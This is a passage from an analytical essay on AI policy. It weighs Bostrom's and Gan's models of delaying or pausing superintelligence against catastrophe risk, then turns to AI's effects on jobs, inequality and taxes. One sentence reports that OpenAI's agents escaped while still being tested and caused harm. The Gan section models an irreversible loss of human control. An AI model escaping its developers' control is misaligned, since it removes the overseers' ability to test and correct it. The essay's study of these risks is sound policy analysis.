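| 90 percent | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.0 percent |

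Each yearly fall is a percentage of the remaining risk, so a fall of 10 percent takes a 20 percent risk to 18 percent. If safety research is slow, waiting reduces the risk only slightly, and launching early is better even when the risk is very high. Long delays are best only when the initial risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate rate.

This result depends largely on the hope of 1,400-year lives. If superintelligence added only 20 years and the risk fell by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch would be when the risk reached 6 percent instead of 19 percent. From a starting risk of 20 percent, that would mean waiting almost 11 years instead of eight months. Bostrom also finds that discounting future years generally lengthens the wait, unless life after a successful launch would also be much better than life today.

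### Fast first, then a pause

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after AI reaches the critical level, because researchers can then study the actual system and use its help. In one scenario, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, and 5 percent for the five years after that. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best pause lasts 1.3 years and lowers the risk to about 10 percent. The best pause is under four months if the risk starts at 5 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent.

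Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly until AI is ready, then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. This is partly an argument against restricting development today, but it is also an argument against releasing a superintelligence as soon as a company has built one. Where tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, Bostrom would base the timing of deployment on their results rather than on a fixed date.

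The advice assumes that the danger comes when people launch the system. If a system can cause harm while its developer is still testing it, as OpenAI's escaped agents did, rushing to develop it is dangerous too. A government might also find it hard to impose a pause when AI is most valuable and rivals are close behind.

Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. A pause that comes too early might seem pointless and discredit later ones. Work could move into military programs or less cooperative countries. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance explosively afterward. A temporary pause could also become permanent. Bostrom considers a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. He assigns no probabilities to these risks and says his analysis does not by itself support any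 particular policy.

Critics object that the reasoning would approve of killing most people to extend the lives of a few. Bostrom notes that the probability of catastrophe can also represent the expected share of humanity that dies. In the simplest version, a 97 percent chance that everyone dies is no worse than killing 97 percent of people for certain and giving the rest 1,400-year lives. Most people would find the certain killing horrifying. If future generations count even slightly, the 97 percent risk of extinction is even worse, because it would probably leave nobody to have descendants.

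Bostrom has replied that the 97 percent figure only marks where life expectancy stops rising and does not mean that such a risk is acceptable. He adds that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that it would produce very unequal outcomes. This answers the charge of endorsing mass killing, but the richer versions still favor launching at high risk. With an initial risk of 50 percent that falls by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch in the timing model comes while the risk is still 32 percent. That result depends on leaving out future generations entirely, a view few people seem to hold without qualification. Bostrom leaves the impersonal side of the question for later work.

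### Gan's scenario

In Jones's and Bostrom's models, catastrophe and economic benefit depend on a single decision to use AI. Gan instead models a laboratory that divides its growing stock of compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The scenario runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent probability of ending in an irreversible loss of human control.

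Part of the risk builds up each month that a model of a given ability exists, and part comes with each step to a stronger model. Safety research produces knowledge that lowers both parts for every later model. Slowing down without doing more safety research increases the total risk, because the same steps remain and dangerous models are around for longer. In the scenario, if development runs at full speed, three quarters of the risk falls in the last three months.

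In Gan's main alternative, the laboratory spends a year using all its compute for safety research, then develops the same models on the original schedule, one year late. Because compute has quadrupled in the meantime, capability research needs only an eighth of it at each stage instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8 percent. Customers get no service for the whole 30 months, so they lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years and all of it over the first two. A company could hardly survive that without public money, so the scenario is more convincing as an estimate of how much service customers would lose for the sake of safety than as a workable policy.

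Several of the most important inputs are judgments or illustrations.

| Input | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Duration at full speed | 18 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Catastrophe risk at full speed | 75 percent | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Catastrophe risk if a government caps each company's risk | 40 percent | AI Futures Project's judgment |
| Time a rival would need to catch up | 12 months | AI Futures Project's judgment |
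| Growth of compute | Doubles every 6 months | Gan's illustration |
| Usual shares for research, safety and customers | 50, 5 and 45 percent | Gan's illustration |
| Effect of safety research | Removes 8.3 percent of later hazard per month | Gan's fit to the 75 and 40 percent |

Gan gets the last figure by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start causes the fall from 75 to 40 percent, then calculating how effective safety research must be to produce that fall. The figure rests on this assumption and the AI Futures Project's opinions, not on any measurement of safety research. The project's 75 percent is also higher than other estimates Gan cites, which include a forecasting group's 25 percent for an AI takeover by 2100 and medians of 5 to 10 percent in surveys of AI researchers.

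The 8 percent result already allows for safety research being only 69 percent as productive as the fitted value. If it were less than 57 percent as productive, no policy in the scenario could keep the monthly hazard under Gan's ceiling and finish within a year of the original schedule. The final model would need to be 57 times safer than it would be without safety research, so its hazard would have to be halved nearly six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months at the fitted productivity with all compute devoted to safety.

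In the paper on allocating compute, Gan finds that a laboratory can reduce the risk of catastrophe without delaying development. If it takes compute from customers early and leaves capability research alone, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. This result depends on the same unmeasured productivity, but it shows that the laboratory has options besides full speed and a slowdown.

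### What a month of delay buys

The value of a life makes it possible to state how much protection a delay must provide. If a one-year delay costs 40 percent of a year's GDP, the adjusted RAND figure, that is about $36,000 per American. At $10 million per life, the delay is worth that cost if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by 0.36 percentage points. (On the same basis, RAND's threshold for a 20-year ban on agents is between about 1.1 and 2.5 points.)

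Medical benefits increase the reduction in risk needed to justify a delay. If AI would halve a death rate of 1 percent, a year's delay means an additional 0.5 percent of people die, so the risk must fall by about 0.86 percentage points. If superintelligence would cure aging, as in Bostrom's model, the lost lives alone require a fall of up to 2.4 points. All three thresholds are based only on people now alive, and they hold only if no rival uses the delay to build the same dangerous system.

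Whether a year can provide that much protection depends on the initial risk and on how quickly safety research reduces it. Bostrom calls a fall of 10 percent a year moderate, while Gan's fitted figure of 8.3 percent a month compounds to a fall of 64 percent a year.

| Initial risk | Gain from a year at Bostrom's moderate rate | Gain at Gan's fitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.1 points | 0.64 points |
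| 5 percent | 0.5 points | 3.2 points |
| 25 percent | 2.5 points | 16 points |

At an initial risk of 1 percent, a year's delay fails all three tests at the moderate rate, and at Gan's rate it passes only the test for lost output. At 25 percent, it passes all three at either rate. Between those levels, the result depends on how productive safety research is. People who put the risk at 5 percent, the middle of AI researchers' estimates, could reasonably oppose a one-year pause if they expect it to remove a tenth of the danger, or favor one if they expect it to remove most of it.

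Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard. Amodei argues that today's models are much better to study than those of 2023, which is a reason to expect more from a month of research now, but his argument gives no estimate of how much more. Measurement is difficult because a catastrophe has not happened, so researchers can observe only lesser failures and have to guess how well fixing those protects against the worst ones. If better evidence assured a regulator that safety research was as productive as Gan's fitted value, the initial safety period could shrink from 12 months to 7.5, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of five years' services instead of 13 percent.

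## Who gains from faster growth and who pays for it

Neither RAND's model nor the models that weigh growth against catastrophe account for who would receive the extra income. GDP doesn't measure this either, so it can rise while most people become worse off.

Suppose an economy consists of nine workers who earn $50,000 each and one owner who earns $150,000. AI raises their total income by 30 percent, from $600,000 to $780,000. If everyone gains 30 percent, each worker gets $65,000 and the owner gets $195,000. But if AI replaces much of the workers' labor, each worker's pay might fall by a fifth, to $40,000, and the owner would get the remaining $420,000.

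With logarithmic utility, a change in income is worth ln(new income / old income).

| Division of the gain | Worker's income | Owner's income | Worker's utility | Owner's utility | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains 30 percent | $65,000 | $195,000 | +0.26 | +0.26 | +0.26 |
| Pay falls by a fifth | $40,000 | $420,000 | −0.22 | +1.03 | −0.10 |

GDP is the same in both cases, but under the unequal division nine people in ten are worse off than before AI, and the average loss equals a 9 percent cut in everyone's income. The average effect becomes a loss once pay falls by about 10 percent. With higher risk aversion, which many of the catastrophe models assume, the owner's gain would count for even less.

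### How income could shift from labor to capital

The labor share is the part of national income that people receive as pay, roughly 60 percent in the United States. Most of the rest goes to the owners of companies, buildings, machines and software. Ownership is much more unequal than pay. According to Federal Reserve data, the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine tenths of corporate shares.

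Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explain changes in the labor share by which tasks people do and which are automated. Suppose production consists of ten tasks that receive equal spending, and people do six of them, so the labor share is 60 percent. If AI takes over one of the six, the share falls to 50 percent, and total pay falls unless output rises by at least 20 percent. If the technology also creates a new task for people, they do six of eleven equally funded tasks, and output needs to rise by only 10 percent to keep total pay the same. Workers therefore do worst when automation saves employers little money and creates no new tasks.

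In 2019 Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that automation reduced American demand for labor by about 0.5 percent a year from 1947 to 1987, while new tasks raised it by about as much. From 1987 to 2017 automation reduced demand by 0.7 percent a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35 percent. AI could widen this gap, because an agent that learns as quickly as a person could take over the new tasks too.

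Korinek and Suh's model adds that wages can rise for a long time before they fall. While people are still essential to many tasks, more machines make each worker more valuable. Once few such tasks remain, workers crowd into them and are no longer scarce. A simplified version shows the pattern. If β is the share of tasks that machines do and K is the number of machines per worker, then with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output per worker (Y) and the wage (w) are

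Y = 1 / (β²/K + (1 − β)²)

w = ((1 − β) × Y)²

The table uses four machines per worker and sets output and wages without automation to 100.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 100 | 100 | 100 percent |
| 25 percent | 173 | 168 | 97 percent |
| 50 percent | 320 | 256 | 80 percent |
| 70 percent | 471 | 199 | 42 percent |
| 80 percent | 500 | 100 | 20 percent |

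As automation goes from 50 to 80 percent of tasks, output rises by more than half and wages fall by about 60 percent. More investment postpones the fall. With 99 machines per worker, wages keep rising until machines do 90 percent of tasks.

This is a problem for premise 1. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the bottlenecks that slow growth also keep human labor valuable, and explosive growth requires removing them. So opponents of restriction who cite the highest growth forecasts are citing the cases in which workers would depend most on redistribution.

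### Evidence on jobs and pay

So far, the clearest warning signs concern young office workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, and sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work language models could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other jobs (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). The shortfall was 15 percent a year earlier.

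Employers hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them. The declines came in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI, while employment was flat or rising in those where they mostly use it as an assistant. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall, and total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by 4 percent, compared with 6 percent across the sample.

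Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the shortfall, and their own checks give reasons for caution. The gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9 when they compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations has also fallen by about 30 points relative to the least exposed since mid-2020, but 13 of those points only reversed the exposed occupations' pandemic boom. Between 2022 and 2024, the payroll data show a gap of 13 points, whereas a large census survey shows a gap of about 2 points, and the true figure could be zero.

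Remote work might explain much of the pattern. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) covers 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in four English-speaking countries up to 2025. Most jobs that AI can affect are ones people can do from home, where juniors are harder to supervise and learn more slowly. Considered separately, high exposure to AI and to remote work each predict a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of hires that go to juniors. When Lambert and Schindler include both, the effect of remote work remains and the effect of AI mostly disappears. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add the same measure of remote work to their payroll data and still find a gap of 15 points. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler rely on online profiles and job advertisements.

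The largest estimate of missing jobs comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the retraining nonprofit RAISE US. They found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, compared with the 33.4 million it would have if the growth trend of 2005 to 2019 had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers blame a lack of hiring more than layoffs, and accept that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among RAISE US's main partners. The nonprofit may therefore be inclined to present the problem as serious but solvable through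 training.

The same jobs show how GDP and employment can diverge. Core white-collar industries, which produce more than 40 percent of American GDP with about 20 percent of the workers, increased their output over three years while their employment shrank, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026).

Other studies find little or no effect. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* finds that the mix of occupations was broadly stable 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out effects above 2 percent on pay and hours in Denmark, and an earlier version of their study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found the same for early-career jobs. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, calculates that American unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among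 the workers most exposed to AI and by 0.85 among the least exposed. That comparison can miss the group in the payroll study because the survey it uses classifies unemployed people by their last job, so people looking for their first job are not assigned an occupation.

Studies disagree about how AI affects pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the investment firm Apollo, reports that real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent in occupations that use AI heavily, with no detectable effect on employment. It estimates a loss of $28 billion a year across 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each, and finds that the lowest earners lost most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead find fewer jobs for young workers but little change in pay, although their data leave out bonuses and overtime. Wage growth for low-paid workers was unusually fast after the pandemic and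 then slowed, which could explain some of Apollo's result.

Nobody can yet attribute a particular number of lost jobs to AI. The occupations most exposed to it also shifted to remote work, hired heavily in 2021 and employ many graduates, so there is no similar group without AI to compare them with. Job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, probably too early for ChatGPT to be the cause, according to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*. Cheaper services may also have offset some losses by creating work elsewhere that no study has traced back to AI.

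### Gains and losses across countries

A country can use AI widely and still collect little tax on the profits. Governments tax corporate profits mainly where companies report them, and most leading AI companies are American. Suppose an American firm pays $6,000 a year for a call center worker in the Philippines and switches to an AI service that costs $1,000. The firm saves $5,000, the AI company receives $1,000, and the Philippines loses the salary and the tax on it. A growth estimate based on American data would include only the gain. Britain and France tax some digital revenue where the customers are, but the Trump administration has threatened tariffs on countries that do this.

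*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that a few companies in rich countries capture most of the value from AI, while poorer countries supply raw materials and insecure, low-paid work preparing data. Cheap models could partly offset this. If utility is logarithmic in income, an extra $100 a year is worth about 48 times as much to someone who earns $1,000 as to someone who earns $50,000. Useful advice from a model to a clinic without a doctor could therefore add a lot to welfare and almost nothing to world GDP. A pause in frontier development would probably not stop models from providing such advice, but a limit on the supply of chips might.

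Medicine is the stronger reason for poorer countries to want fast progress in frontier AI, since they have more deaths from infectious diseases and less money to treat them. But their patients may still have to wait for a drug after it is discovered. Effective drug combinations for HIV became available in rich countries in 1996, at more than $10,000 per patient a year. Most African patients went without them until after 2001, when the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a version for $350 a year and donors began paying for treatment on a large scale. If scientists had found the drugs a year earlier, many of those patients would probably still have had to wait for the lower price and donor funding. Even so, a restriction that delayed a cure could lead to deaths in countries that had no say in the decision.

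### Would growth pay for redistribution?

Opponents of restriction reply that a larger economy can compensate the people who lose. In the example with nine workers, paying each one $10,000 would restore their old incomes. The payments would take a third of the owner's gain and leave the owner with $330,000, more than twice as much as before AI. Preventing the change would also protect the workers, but it would give up the $180,000 of extra income.

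Current job losses look small by this standard. Even if AI caused all 1.5 million missing jobs, and each would have paid $80,000 a year, replacing the income would cost $120 billion a year, or about 0.4 percent of American GDP. By the adjusted RAND estimate, a one-year delay would cost 40 percent of GDP. This comparison somewhat understates what insurance would cost, because the growth behind the 40 percent would come from AI agents that displace far more people than AI has so far.

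A pause is also a poor way to help people already having trouble finding work, since employers could keep automating with existing models. A tools-only rule would protect jobs more directly, but in RAND's model it removes most of AI's contribution to growth.

The economist Michael Strain thinks rich countries could absorb very fast change. In Project Syndicate's *How Much AI-Driven Productivity Growth Do We Want?* (2026), he argues that productivity growth of 5 or 6 percent a year, compared with a peak of about 3 percent in the 1990s boom, would clearly do more good than harm. Strain acknowledges that average wages in Britain stagnated or fell for at least the last two decades of the 18th century, and that many people in the American Rust Belt would have preferred slower change. He counters that 18th-century Britain had neither a modern safety net nor broad access to education, and that people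 alive today benefit because earlier generations did not stop industrialization.

This view has some historical support. Japan and West Germany had productivity growth of roughly 6 to 8 percent a year from 1950 to 1973, with low or falling unemployment. But they were adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, and their new factories needed workers. If AI agents did most of the new work, high productivity growth would not bring the same demand for labor.

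A safety net also has to pay enough. David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found in 2013 that additional government transfers replaced only about a tenth of the household earnings that American regions lost to competition from Chinese imports between 1990 and 2007. The country could have afforded more. Congress has acted faster when a loss was sudden and affected nearly everyone, as in the pandemic. It expanded the child tax credit in 2021, and child poverty fell to 5.2 percent. After the expansion expired, the rate rose to 12.4 percent in 2022.

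Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, who co-founded RAISE US, has "almost no confidence" that the federal government will deal with AI's effects on jobs (*Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). The tax system adds to the problem because payroll taxes bring in about a third of federal revenue and the corporate income tax only about a tenth. If income moved from wages to profits, revenue could shrink just as more people needed help, unless Congress taxed capital more heavily.

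The people who gained most would have a reason to oppose such taxes and the means to do it. In a 2014 study of 1,779 policy questions, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page found that American policy followed the preferences of the affluent and of organized interests far more closely than those of average citizens. Critics pointed out that the affluent and the middle class agree on most of these questions, so the study may exaggerate the imbalance. But workers whom employers no longer need would also lose the leverage of striking, which helped earlier generations win a share of industrial growth. Growth could therefore pay for redistribution, but that is a weak reason to expect redistribution to happen.

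### Whether growth is the right aim

O'Neill and colleagues belong to the post-growth school, which argues that rich countries should stop pursuing GDP growth, a goal both sides of this exchange mostly share. The school gives three main reasons: production remains closely tied to energy and material use, extra income adds little to well-being once people's needs are met, and growth in rich countries is slowing anyway.

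O'Neill and colleagues call their alternative satisficing: a society tries to reach several minimum standards, such as health, education and a stable climate, without maximizing any single measure. For AI, they favor tools over agents. They also suggest capping data centers' energy use, because they expect efficiency gains to increase production rather than reduce resource use. They want shared ownership of AI, since taxing income leaves wealth, and the power that comes with it, with the same people.

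The claim about income is the weakest part of the post-growth argument. Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers found in 2023 that most Americans' happiness keeps rising with income well above $100,000 a year, although it levels off for the unhappiest fifth. Each further dollar adds less, as logarithmic utility implies. The post-growth argument also applies mainly to rich countries, and it hardly affects the case for faster medical research, because its advocates count health among the needs societies should meet.

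The critique is more persuasive about work. O'Neill and colleagues compared 417 occupations and found that in 2013 the jobs easiest to automate tended to be the least satisfying. With 2023 estimates that account for language models, the relationship weakens or reverses, and the exposed jobs include teaching and therapy. A check that replaced a teacher's salary would not replace the work, so O'Neill and colleagues prefer guaranteed jobs to a universal basic income. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three Democratic presidents, similarly wants the government to aim for full employment and use revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

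### Reasons to slow down and reasons to tax

Lost income is mainly a reason for taxes and insurance, because a government can replace it with money directed to the people who need it. Profits that escape taxation are a reason for new tax rules, and pollution from data centers is a reason for an emissions tax. A limit on frontier training would affect these problems only indirectly and would also delay benefits that nobody objects to.

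The speed of change is a better reason for delay, since people need time to retrain. In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers (range 6 to 16 million) may have to change occupations over the next decade. Only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining, and more than 70 percent of the shrinking employment is in the lower-paid two fifths of jobs. Over ten years, 11 million moves average 1.1 million a year, in a country where employers hire about 5 million people a month. If the same change took three years, the average would be 3.7 million a year, and many of those workers would be competing for the same openings. Slower progress would help in that case, but so would wage insurance and paid training, with less lost output.

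The case for delay is stronger if unequal gains could become permanent. A government can correct a bad tax law later, but perhaps not after a few owners have gained enough power to block the correction. It could then make sense to wait until the taxes or public ownership stakes are in place, but only if waiting leads to those laws. If Congress did not pass them during a two-year pause, workers would face the same risk two years later, in a poorer economy than they would have had without the pause.
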